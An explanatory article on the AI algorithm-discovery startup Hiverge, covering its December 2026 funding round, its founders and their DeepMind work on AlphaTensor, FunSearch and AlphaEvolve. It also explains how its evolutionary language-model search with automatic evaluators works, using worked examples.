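# Hiverge: its $40 million funding round and the use of AI to discover algorithms

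## What is Hiverge, and what did it raise in December 2026?

Hiverge is a small company in Cambridge, England, that uses artificial intelligence to discover algorithms, the step-by-step procedures software uses to turn an input into an answer. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, founded it with Hamza Fawzi, a Cambridge mathematician and Alhussein's brother. Their product, the Hive, uses language models (AI systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that can write text and code) to generate possible algorithms for a customer's problem, then selects among them with automatic tests. On 3 December 2026, news came out that investors had put $40 million into the company.

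### The December round

Plural, a European venture capital firm, led the round. *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia and some of Hiverge's earlier investors joined it. Hiverge plans to spend the money on expanding its research and infrastructure teams, developing the platform further and sales. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026) appeared at the same minute as Dina's article, 14:00 GMT, which suggests that both outlets worked from one announcement under embargo. The two articles are better read as a single account, largely the company's own.

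Dina gives the amount and the main investors but no series letter (startups usually label their rounds "Series A", "Series B" and so on), valuation or revenue. A valuation would show how much of the company the investors bought: $40 million buys a fifth of a company worth $200 million after the deal, but a tenth of one worth $400 million. Revenue would show whether customers are paying substantial amounts for the Hive or still trying it out. Without either figure, the round is evidence that some professional investors expect Hiverge to grow, but it is hard to conclude much more.

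Plural supplied only part of the $40 million, and even the full amount would be less than 4% of what the firm had raised two weeks earlier. It had raised €1 billion, about $1.1 billion, to invest in European defence, energy, space and AI infrastructure companies, according to Stanislavova (2026), in *Estonia’s Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech*. That was more than the whole Baltic venture capital and private equity industry raised in 2025. Plural's founders include Taavet Hinrikus of the money-transfer company Wise and Sten Tamkivi, a former Skype executive.

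At an event in London on 14 October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced planned investments in five startups. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) lists them as Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, argued that all five fit Nvidia's commercial strategy. Foresight, for instance, sells software that helps builders finish data centres sooner, and Nvidia sells the chips that go inside. Hiverge presumably fits because faster algorithms for AI training and scientific computing make Nvidia's chips more useful to buyers.

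Nvidia also invests in many companies. Butcher counts 14 European funding rounds that it joined in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and the London announcement followed its promise in September 2025 of £2 billion for British AI startups. We can therefore infer less about Hiverge from Nvidia's investment than we could from that of an investor that makes only two or three a year.

### The seed round and the size of the company

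Hiverge had announced one earlier funding round, a $5 million seed in September 2025, when it began operating publicly. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, reported that the Seattle firm Flying Fish Ventures led the round, joined by Ahren Innovation Capital, Alpha Intelligence Capital and, as an individual investor, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Tech.eu's funding database still listed the seed as Hiverge's only round on 21 September 2026, so adding the $40 million round gives the total of about $45 million that Dina reports.

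The company had six employees when it raised its seed round. Built In's *Hiverge*, a page on a jobs site, later put the number at 11. On that count, the new round comes to more than $3.5 million per employee, so the investors presumably expect a lot of hiring or heavy spending on computing, which searches of this kind use a lot of. Built In and the Tech.eu database both place the headquarters in London, but the company's own release has a Cambridge dateline, and the jobs on Built In's page are in Cambridge. Quested (2025), in *Hiverge clinches $5m to build ‘algorithm factory’*, also gives a registered office in Station Road, Cambridge.

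Alhussein Fawzi told Kahn that Hiverge would use the seed money to "transition from research to building out our product". The company planned to offer the Hive through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon and Google, where businesses choose software to run on rented servers. A customer would point the Hive at its own code, and the system would find the slow parts, generate better algorithms for them and send recommendations to the customer's engineers. Kahn says the product is meant for small and medium businesses, which cannot afford a team of algorithm specialists and rely on off-the-shelf software.

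Hiverge has named two customers so far. Airbus has used the Hive to plan which images its observation satellites take. Quantinuum is a quantum computing company whose head of product development, Konstantinos Meichanetzidis, endorsed the Hive in Hiverge's September 2025 release, reprinted in insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025). Dina adds that Hiverge has other customers in high-performance computing, logistics and finance, but doesn't name them. The custom of Airbus and Quantinuum is a good sign for the technology, but both employ plenty of specialists, so it doesn't show whether a delivery firm with two programmers could use the Hive unaided, as Hiverge originally pitched.

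### What the Hive sells

Kahn mentions delivery routing as one of the uses, and it is a simple way to explain the business. A van leaves a depot, visits every customer on its list and comes back. An algorithm takes the list of addresses and produces the order in which to visit them.

An algorithm is any precise procedure that gets from the one to the other. The most obvious algorithm is to measure every possible order and keep the shortest. It always finds the best route, and it is useless for all but the shortest lists, because the number of orders grows explosively. With *n* stops there are

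*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 2 × 1

of them. Ten stops give about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check in a moment. Twenty stops give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a machine that checked a billion orders every second would need 77 years. Cleverer exact methods do far better than this, but they too can become slow when a company has hundreds of vans, promised delivery times and drivers who must take breaks.

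So companies use heuristics, which are rules that usually give a good answer quickly but do not guarantee the best one. In the classic routing heuristic, drivers always go to the nearest customer not yet visited. Suppose the depot lies on a straight road, with one customer 1 km to the east, another 2 km to the west and a third 5 km to the east. The van goes first to the customer 1 km away. From there the western customer is 3 km away and the far eastern one 4 km, so the van turns back west, then drives 7 km to the last customer and 5 km home. This route is 16 km long, while going west first and then east takes only 14 km.

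Two wasted kilometres matter little, but similar waste every day across a large fleet costs a significant amount of money. A company could try countless other heuristics, and the best one depends on its streets, vans and orders.

A language model can write a new routing heuristic in seconds, but it is hard to know whether the heuristic is any good. In a talk in autumn 2025, Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, Alhussein Fawzi said that someone who asked a chatbot for a new and faster algorithm would get either one that did not work or one that already existed. He was describing the chatbots of the time, used on their own. His remedy was to let the model make many attempts, most of them bad, and to test them all.

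The evaluator is code that runs each candidate program the language model proposes, checks that the output is valid and scores the program. For the delivery company, it might run the candidate on last month's orders, reject it if it leaves out a customer or overloads a van, and otherwise add up the kilometres. A heuristic that needs 14 km scores better than one that needs 16 km. Because nobody has to read the programs to compare them, the search can test far more candidates than a team of engineers could.

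The customer decides what the evaluator measures, such as cost, energy or the number of times somebody has to move a part. In the talk, Fawzi showed the files for a problem that used the last of these measures: a text file describing the task for the language model, an evaluation file defining what to improve, and a folder of data on the situations the algorithm would have to handle.

A Hiverge customer brings a problem, a way to score answers and some data, and the Hive searches for a program that scores better than the customer's current one. The result is ordinary code that the customer's engineers can read and run, and the company says customers keep control of their intellectual property.

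Hiverge describes its work in grander terms. Its job advert *Fullstack Engineer (Product & Open Source)* gives the company's mission as building "algorithmic superintelligence", which it defines as an engine that automatically writes algorithms for the most critical optimisation problems. The definition is closer to the product than the slogan is. An optimisation problem has many permissible answers and a number that measures how good each one is, as with the van and its kilometres. The method can't be used where nobody can define such a number, because the evaluator would have nothing to compute.

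### The founders

Alhussein Fawzi, the chief executive, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In the Mindstone talk, he dates the idea behind the company to about May 2018. He had noticed that most algorithms in use were decades old and meant for everybody, and he wondered whether a machine could invent new ones for each use. He later led the teams behind AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices, and FunSearch, which used language models to make a mathematical discovery. RAISE Summit's biography lists one paper in *Nature* in 2022 and another in 2023, and an MIT Innovators Under 35 award in 2023 for his work on finding algorithms with machine learning.

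Bernardino Romera-Paredes, the chief technology officer, worked with him on both systems. He was also on the team that made AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which led to a Nobel Prize. Kahn's article opens by crediting both men with AlphaFold, but the company credits only Romera-Paredes in its release. This matches Fawzi's own account that he was in the DeepMind science team that produced AlphaFold but was working on algorithms.

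Hamza Fawzi is a co-founder of Hiverge and, according to the company's release, its chief science officer. Kahn's article, dated a day earlier, calls him a co-founder who serves as "a technical advisor", and Dina calls him the third co-founder. The company should be the best source for his title, but Kahn's description may reflect how he divides his time, because he is also a professor in Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics. He specialises in mathematical optimisation, the theory of problems like the delivery van's.

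According to the release, the founders also worked on the early stages of AlphaEvolve, a later Google system that searches for better algorithms in a similar way. Google has used it to improve its data centres, chip design and AI model training. Hiverge is selling other companies a kind of tool that its founders' former employer already has in-house.

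## How did the founders' work at DeepMind lead to this method?

The Hive builds on three Google DeepMind systems: AlphaTensor (2022), FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Each searched for algorithms and scored them automatically. AlphaTensor searched by playing a mathematical game, FunSearch by rewriting a single function in a computer program, and AlphaEvolve by rewriting whole programs.

### AlphaTensor: finding algorithms by playing a game

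A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the commonest jobs computers do. Neural networks, computer graphics and scientific simulations all depend on it. Take two 2×2 matrices and number their entries from left to right and top to bottom, so that the first holds *a*₁ to *a*₄ and the second *b*₁ to *b*₄. The four entries of their product are:

- *c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₃
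- *c*₂ = *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₄
- *c*₃ = *a*₃*b*₁ + *a*₄*b*₃
- *c*₄ = *a*₃*b*₂ + *a*₄*b*₄

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. His method starts with these products:

- *m*₁ = (*a*₁ + *a*₄)(*b*₁ + *b*₄)
- *m*₂ = (*a*₃ + *a*₄)*b*₁
- *m*₃ = *a*₁(*b*₂ − *b*₄)
- *m*₄ = *a*₄(*b*₃ − *b*₁)
- *m*₅ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*b*₄
- *m*₆ = (*a*₃ − *a*₁)(*b*₁ + *b*₂)
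- *m*₇ = (*a*₂ − *a*₄)(*b*₃ + *b*₄)

The rest is addition and subtraction:

- *c*₁ = *m*₁ + *m*₄ − *m*₅ + *m*₇
- *c*₂ = *m*₃ + *m*₅
- *c*₃ = *m*₂ + *m*₄
- *c*₄ = *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₆

The second entry, *m*₃ + *m*₅, expands to *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₁*b*₄ + *a*₁*b*₄ + *a*₂*b*₄. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct value, *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₄.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worthwhile when the matrix entries are single numbers. It becomes worthwhile when the entries are themselves large matrices, because adding two large matrices takes far less work than multiplying them. A 4×4 matrix, for example, can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method then needs seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 instead of the standard 64.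 With repeated splitting, the work of multiplying two *N*×*N* matrices grows roughly as *N*^2.81 instead of *N*³.

For half a century, nobody found a method that could handle blocks in this way with fewer than 49 multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for one into a single-player game.

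The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an *a*, a *b* and a *c*. A cell contains 1 if the product of that *a* and that *b* is one of the terms in that *c*, and 0 otherwise. For example, *c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₃, so two of the tensor's eight 1s are in the cells for (*a*₁, *b*₁, *c*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₃, *c*₁).

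On each move the player writes down three lists of numbers. The list *u* gives the amount of each *a* to add together, *v* does the same for the *b*s, and *w* gives the amount of the resulting product that goes into each *c*. Multiplying the three lists together cell by cell gives a simple tensor, and the player subtracts it from the current one:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w*

The player wins when every cell is zero. Each move corresponds to one multiplication of a sum of *a*s by a sum of *b*s, so a game won in seven moves gives an algorithm with seven multiplications. The algorithm is certain to be correct because the moves add up exactly to the starting tensor.

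The standard method removes one 1 per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's first product, *m*₁, uses the list (1, 0, 0, 1) three times and so subtracts 1 from eight cells. Two of those cells contained 1s and become zero, but the other six contained zeros and become −1, so the tensor now has 12 cells to clear instead of eight. A player who considered only the immediate gain would never make this move, which is why looking ahead helps in this game.

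AlphaTensor was an adaptation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that had taught itself chess and Go. A neural network suggested moves and estimated how many more were needed, while a search procedure explored what might follow. The program lost one point for each move. The game has far more possible moves than chess or Go, with over a trillion at each step in most of the interesting cases. To give the network solved examples, the researchers chose moves at random and added them up, which produced 5 million tensors whose solutions they already knew. Training took a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing games.

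The most famous result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The algorithm relies on that rule, so it would give wrong answers for ordinary numbers, where Strassen's 49 was still the record. AlphaTensor did find improvements in ordinary arithmetic for other sizes, such as a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of the previous record of 80. Fawzi and colleagues put the algorithms online, and anyone can check them by expanding the brackets.

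A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to Hiverge's business. The researchers added a penalty for the time an algorithm took on a particular chip, first an Nvidia graphics processor and then one of Google's own AI chips. AlphaTensor found algorithms that ran faster than Strassen's on large matrices, even though they used as many multiplications and more additions, because the software that prepares code for the chip could merge their steps more efficiently. The number of multiplications was therefore an imperfect guide to speed. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other, which supports Fawzi's idea of inventing a new algorithm for each use, at least for this one operation.

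According to the paper's contribution statement, Alhussein Fawzi conceived the project with support from Romera-Paredes and Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind research leader. The two founders were among five authors who contributed equally. Hamza Fawzi was not an author of the paper, but he is among those thanked in it for discussions about using machine learning in mathematics.

### FunSearch: from a trained player to a language model

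AlphaTensor could work only on operations that can be written as a tensor, and its network was designed for tensors. A rule for routing vans or packing boxes doesn't have that form.

Almost any procedure can be written as a computer program, so a system that searches through programs is much more general. But most random changes to a program break it. Researchers in genetic programming had been evolving programs since long before language models, but they had to decide by hand which changes to allow, often separately for each problem. A language model trained on enormous amounts of human code can suggest sensible changes without such rules. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used one in this way in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and named their system FunSearch because it searches through functions.

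The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code that was already open to outside developers, and did not train it on their problems. Because language models often invent false answers, the researchers paired Codey with an evaluator. Google DeepMind (2023) said the aim was to identify the model's very best ideas and build only on those. The researchers thought the model made little use of a problem's context and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea, so they drew about a million samples from it to get their results.

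FunSearch also kept the model's task small. A person wrote a skeleton, the fixed part of the program, and left one function for the model to rewrite. FunSearch repeatedly gave the model two of the better versions so far, asked for a new one, and tested the result.

The team's best-known application was the cap set problem, which the mathematician Terence Tao once called "perhaps my favourite open question". The problem is to find the largest collection of *n*-digit strings, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, that contains no line. Three strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 01 and 02 form a line. For *n* = 2, the largest collection has four strings, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to *n* = 6.

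The skeleton for this problem built a collection one string at a time, always adding the highest-priority string that did not complete a line. The model wrote only the function that set the priorities, starting from one that gave every string the same priority.

With *n* = 8 there are 6,561 strings, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 with no line. The previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so a single run would probably have missed it. This low success rate was enough because a computer can easily check an answer by testing every pair of strings to see whether the third string on their line is also in the collection.

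The team also improved an estimate of how fast the largest collections grow. If the largest one for *n* digits has *c*ₙ strings, growth is measured by the highest value that *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) can approach as *n* varies. The collection of 512 gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, but mathematicians had already used longer strings to show that the value is at least 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised this lower bound to 2.2184. Reading the program, the researchers noticed that it treated the 12 digits as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within a group left the result unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller search, and reached 2.2202.

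That was the largest improvement in 20 years, although it closed less than 1% of the gap to the best upper limit, 2.756. It also depended on the researchers, who would have learned very little from a list of more than 200,000 strings but could read a few lines of code and see how to narrow the search. Hiverge still offers this advantage when it gives customers ordinary code.

FunSearch's other main test was closer to commerce. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Computer scientists usually compare new heuristics with two simple ones. "First fit" uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit" uses the fullest bin that can still take the item. This table gives the bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum:

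| Test cases | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (fewest items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (most items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The OR sets are a public benchmark. The Weibull sets come from a statistical distribution that resembles many real scheduling jobs, and the team evolved separate heuristics for them. If the minimum were 10,000 bins, best fit would use 379 extra bins (3.79%) and FunSearch would use three (0.03%).

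A simple rule produced these gains. Suppose a 10 kg item could go into a bin with room for 12 kg or one with room for 40 kg. Best fit puts it in the fuller bin, leaving a 2 kg gap that later items may never fill. FunSearch's heuristics tended to use the fuller bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise to use the emptier one, which left a larger and more useful space.

For the OR benchmark, the team ran the search on generated cases of the same size as OR1 and only afterwards tested the heuristic on the benchmark itself. The heuristic's lead over best fit grew on the larger sets, which is good evidence that the search had found a rule that works generally. The choice of baselines is weaker, because the table compares FunSearch with first fit and best fit, which are popular, but not with the heuristics other researchers had already evolved that beat best fit by keeping track of earlier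 items.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues said the method worked best with an efficient evaluator, a score that registered small improvements, and a part of the program that a person could isolate for the model to rewrite. Proving theorems was outside its scope, because it was unclear how to score a proof that was only partly right. Packing and scheduling suited it much better, and the team expected that tailored algorithms would "soon become common practice".

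Romera-Paredes is the paper's first author and Alhussein Fawzi is its last, a position usually given to a project's senior researcher. Hamza Fawzi is not an author. The paper also lists Omar Fawzi, who worked at the University of Lyon and is not a Hiverge founder.

### AlphaEvolve: whole programs and Google's own systems

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch. FunSearch could rewrite 10 or 20 lines of Python in one function, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in almost any programming language, including several parts of a program at once. AlphaEvolve can spend hours testing a candidate on many processors, whereas FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one. AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once.

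The language models had improved too. AlphaEvolve combined two versions of Google's Gemini, using Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the slower Pro to produce better suggestions. It needed only thousands of samples, where FunSearch had used millions. It also did better as its models improved, whereas FunSearch had not benefited from larger models. The researchers switched off parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Results got worse when they used only a small model, when they let the system rewrite only one function, and when they made it start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes.

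Matrix multiplication was one of the first problems they gave AlphaEvolve. It started with a standard program that looks for solutions by making many small numerical adjustments, and improved how that program searched, rather than playing a game as AlphaTensor had. The improved program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may involve the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. The method also works for ordinary numbers, which are a special case of complex ones. It therefore beat Strassen's 49 outside modulo 2 arithmetic, after 56 years. The method has limited practical value for ordinary matrices, because some of the 48 steps multiply complex numbers, and each of those takes several ordinary multiplications.

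AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication in all. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal was to construct the best possible object. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The team published the constructions, so outsiders can check these results.

The gains inside Google matter more to a business customer, and one of them came from a new version of the bin packing problem. Google's data centres have to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve began with the heuristic Google was using and found a replacement a few lines long. Let *p* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *q* the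 fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is then

−(*p* + *q* + *q*/*p* + *p*/*q*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Google's other objectives. The last two terms penalise imbalance. If a job would take half of each resource on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on another, that one scores −5.25, so the job goes to the first.

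The team tested the heuristic in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then deployed it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. They preferred it to a heuristic trained by deep reinforcement learning, the technique behind AlphaTensor, because it performed better and engineers could understand and debug it.

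A saving of 0.7% is worth a lot to Google. It would free 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million, but less than one for a firm that rents 100. A small firm's software is probably less well tuned, though, so there may be more room to improve it.

AlphaEvolve also improved one of Google's matrix multiplication kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the kernel's work into pieces, which made it 23% faster on average than the version experts had designed. The team used half of the matrix shapes that came up in practice for the search and kept the other half for testing. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time.

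AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used program for a central step in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. It made the step 32% faster in one configuration by editing code that a compiler had already optimised and that was never meant for people to edit. The researchers compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. In a fourth project, on chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Google's other design tools independently caught the same flaw.

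Google itself measured the figures for data centres and kernels, on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. I would still be surprised if they were badly wrong, since Google put the new scheduling heuristic and the matrix multiplication kernel into daily use. The figures are evidence that the general method works on software that good engineers had already improved.

### AlphaEvolve since 2025, and the founders' part in it

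Other researchers have since built on AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a paper from November 2025, mentions a result closely related to the delivery van problem.

According to the paper, researchers used AlphaEvolve to establish new results on the limits of fast algorithms, specifically how hard it is even to approximate the shortest route. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers applied the system to a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decoding it. For the system's first anniversary, the AlphaEvolve team described its uses in areas from physics to electricity grids in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google Cloud also offers AlphaEvolve to businesses.

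Google DeepMind's latest work on algorithms adds mathematical proof. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of AI agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes, and proved them correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The improved algorithms are up to 290 times more efficient, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). Unlike the tests that FunSearch relied on, a proof covers every possible input.

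Hiverge's founders can claim only a small part of the credit for AlphaEvolve. The AlphaEvolve paper has 18 authors, and neither Alhussein Fawzi nor Romera-Paredes is one of them. The paper thanks both men, along with Ankit Anand, for "early explorations and insightful discussions", which fits Hiverge's statement that its founders worked on the early stages. Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog designed and built the first version. Both had also worked on AlphaTensor and FunSearch, and six of FunSearch's 12 authors also co-wrote AlphaEvolve. Much of the expertise behind the method therefore stayed at Google for at least the next stage of its development.

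## How does the Hive find an algorithm?

The Hive runs an evolutionary program search, a repeated cycle in which language models alter the best candidates so far and an evaluator selects which to keep. Hiverge keeps the code private but has described the cycle in outline. The fullest account is in *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (Finger, Rapp et al., 2026), a chemistry paper by the three founders, two colleagues and researchers at Quantinuum. Google has published more about AlphaEvolve, a similar system, and other teams have released systems like it. These give a good idea of how the rest of the Hive probably works, although Hiverge may do some of it differently.

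### What the customer supplies

A customer gives the Hive a codebase, a description of the problem, an evaluator and some sample data. The codebase has to contain a starting version of the algorithm, but that version can be useless. In the Mindstone talk, Alhussein Fawzi showed a planner for an Airbus contest. It began as a Python function that did essentially nothing and was 1,600 lines long after the search.

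The customer can also supply a fixed skeleton, as in FunSearch. In the chemistry study, the skeleton built and tested quantum circuits, and the Hive rewrote the function that decided what went into them. The researchers gave this function naive logic at the start to avoid pushing the search in any particular direction. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends starting with a reasonable program, but not a highly tuned one, because that would leave little room for improvement. A company with carefully tuned software might therefore do better to submit a simpler version of it.

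The description can also include ideas for solving the problem. A typical prompt in the chemistry study named the software libraries to use, ruled out any approach that ran more circuits, and listed eight techniques, such as giving the five most promising operations a quick test before choosing one. Finger and colleagues acknowledge that human choices like these may bias which algorithms the search can find.

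The evaluator is probably the hardest part to get right. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, most customers score a candidate by applying a formula to its answer, timing it on real hardware, running it in a simulation, or using it to train a model and testing that model on new data. The same candidate should always get the same score, or the search may select candidates that scored well by luck.

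Sometimes an expert can tell which of two answers is better but cannot write down a formula. Google advises showing the expert many pairs of answers, fitting a statistical model to the choices and using that model as the evaluator. This extends the method to some matters of judgement, although the search will also optimise for any mistakes in the model.

Hiverge has published a command-line tool, *Hive-CLI*, that shows part of the next step. The user describes the experiment in a configuration file, and the tool bundles the code so it can run on other machines. The user can then follow the experiment on a dashboard.

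### The cycle

In outline, the search works like this:

```
score the starting program and put it in the store
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a strong program from the store
    add some context, such as another strong program
    ask a language model for a changed version
    run the changed version in a sandbox
    if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer:
        discard it
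    otherwise:
        score it and put it in the store
return the program with the best score
```

The language model can write a whole new version or only the lines it changes. It can do this with little instruction. For FunSearch's prompts, Romera-Paredes and colleagues sorted two earlier functions by score, named them "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", and added the first line of an unwritten "priority_v2". The model then completed "priority_v2", often as a variation on the two earlier functions.

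A sandbox is an isolated environment where a faulty program can't harm anything outside it. The Hive runs many sandboxes in parallel, and they can include graphics processors rented in the cloud. FunSearch typically used 15 processes to write programs and 150 to test them, because testing took longer. On Google Cloud, an AlphaEvolve search can have up to 30 candidates in progress at once and produce up to 100,000 in total (100 by default). Hiverge's public descriptions of the Hive don't include such figures, so it is hard to estimate the cost of a search.

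Some candidates never finish, perhaps because they contain an endless loop. FunSearch discarded any that exceeded its time limit. Google Cloud recommends stopping a candidate after 30 minutes at most, giving it a very bad score and attaching a note about what went wrong, which can help the model avoid the same mistake. For slow tests, it suggests running a quick check on every candidate and a full evaluation only on the promising ones.

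Google also advises customers to treat correctness as pass or fail, separate from the score. If a wrong answer only lowered the score, a program could make up for it by being very fast. The evaluator in the chemistry study, for instance, checked that a circuit did not refer to more qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) than were available. The researchers first rewarded accuracy. Once the programs were accurate enough, the researchers rewarded circuits that used fewer resources and stayed accurate.

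### A worked example

Suppose a company packs items into bins that hold 10 kg each. As in FunSearch's bin packing test, it must place each item before the next one arrives. It currently uses a rule called first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room.

A language model then proposes a rule that, like FunSearch's heuristics, avoids leaving small gaps, in this case of 1 or 2 kg:

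```
for each open bin, in order:
    gap = room left in the bin − size of the item
    if gap is 0, or gap is at least 3:
        put the item in this bin and stop
open a new bin for the item
```

The evaluator tries both rules on items of 4, 4, 6 and 6 kg:

| Item | First fit | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | Bin 1, now 4 kg | Bin 1, now 4 kg |
| 4 kg | Bin 1, now 8 kg | Bin 2, now 4 kg |
| 6 kg | Bin 2, now 6 kg | Bin 1, now full |
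| 6 kg | Bin 3, now 6 kg | Bin 2, now full |
| **Bins used** | **3** | **2** |

The items weigh 20 kg in total, so no rule could use fewer than two bins. The evaluator must also check that no bin is overloaded, or a candidate that put all four items in one bin would appear to win.

The gap rule goes into the store with a better score than first fit, and later prompts are more likely to include it. But suppose only the two 4 kg items arrive. First fit puts both in one bin, while the gap rule uses two.

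The better rule therefore depends on the data. Let *p* be the fraction of days on which all four items arrive, and suppose that only the two 4 kg items arrive on the other days. The average number of bins that first fit uses is

3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

and the gap rule always uses two. The gap rule is better only if 1 + 2*p* is more than 2, which means that *p* must be more than one half. If the company's sample came from a busy month, the search could choose the gap rule even though first fit would be better over the whole year.

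A longer search would not find a rule that is best on both kinds of day, because both begin with two 4 kg items and the rule has to decide whether to put them together before anything distinguishes the two days. The company could solve this by giving the program more information, such as the number of items due that day. A person who knows the business may identify the missing information sooner than a search that can use only the data in its folder.

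A disadvantage of Fawzi's idea of a new algorithm for each use is therefore that the company may have to search again when its orders change. It should also test the winning algorithm on held-out cases, which are problems it kept out of the search. In this example, those cases would need to come from both quiet and busy months.

### How these searches keep variety

The simplest search, which always alters the program with the highest score, would soon fill the store with near copies of one idea. A different idea might lead further, but its first version would often score badly and disappear. *RankEvolve* (2026), which describes a search for better ways to retrieve documents, says that always picking the best candidate "would quickly stagnate the search".

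Many systems deal with this by dividing the programs into populations, called islands, that develop separately, so an idea that dominates one island does not immediately displace the ideas on the others. FunSearch periodically cleared the worse half of its islands and restarted each with a copy of a top program from a surviving one. Other systems, such as the one in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), copy good programs to neighbouring islands. That system keeps up to 25 algorithms on five islands by default. When it chooses a program to alter, it takes an island's best one 70% of the time and otherwise explores the alternatives.

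Researchers often combine islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid. In *RankEvolve*, one axis of the grid is the length of the code and the other is how much a program differs from the rest. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell. A short program that scores 80 can therefore survive alongside a long one that scores 90, and a later change might raise the short one's score to 95.

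An experiment in *CodeEvolve* (2025) suggests that the grid improves the results. The paper compared two versions of the grid with a plain list that dropped its lowest-scoring program whenever a better one arrived. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used a grid.

Using several language models can also produce variety. According to Quantinuum's *We're Using AI to Discover New Quantum Algorithms* (2026), the Hive combined Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron in a later project, without training any of them further. AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud allows at most two models in one search, and both must be versions of Gemini. Models from different companies might well suggest different ideas, but Quantinuum reports no comparison with a search that used only the best of the five, so it is unclear how much the mixture helped.

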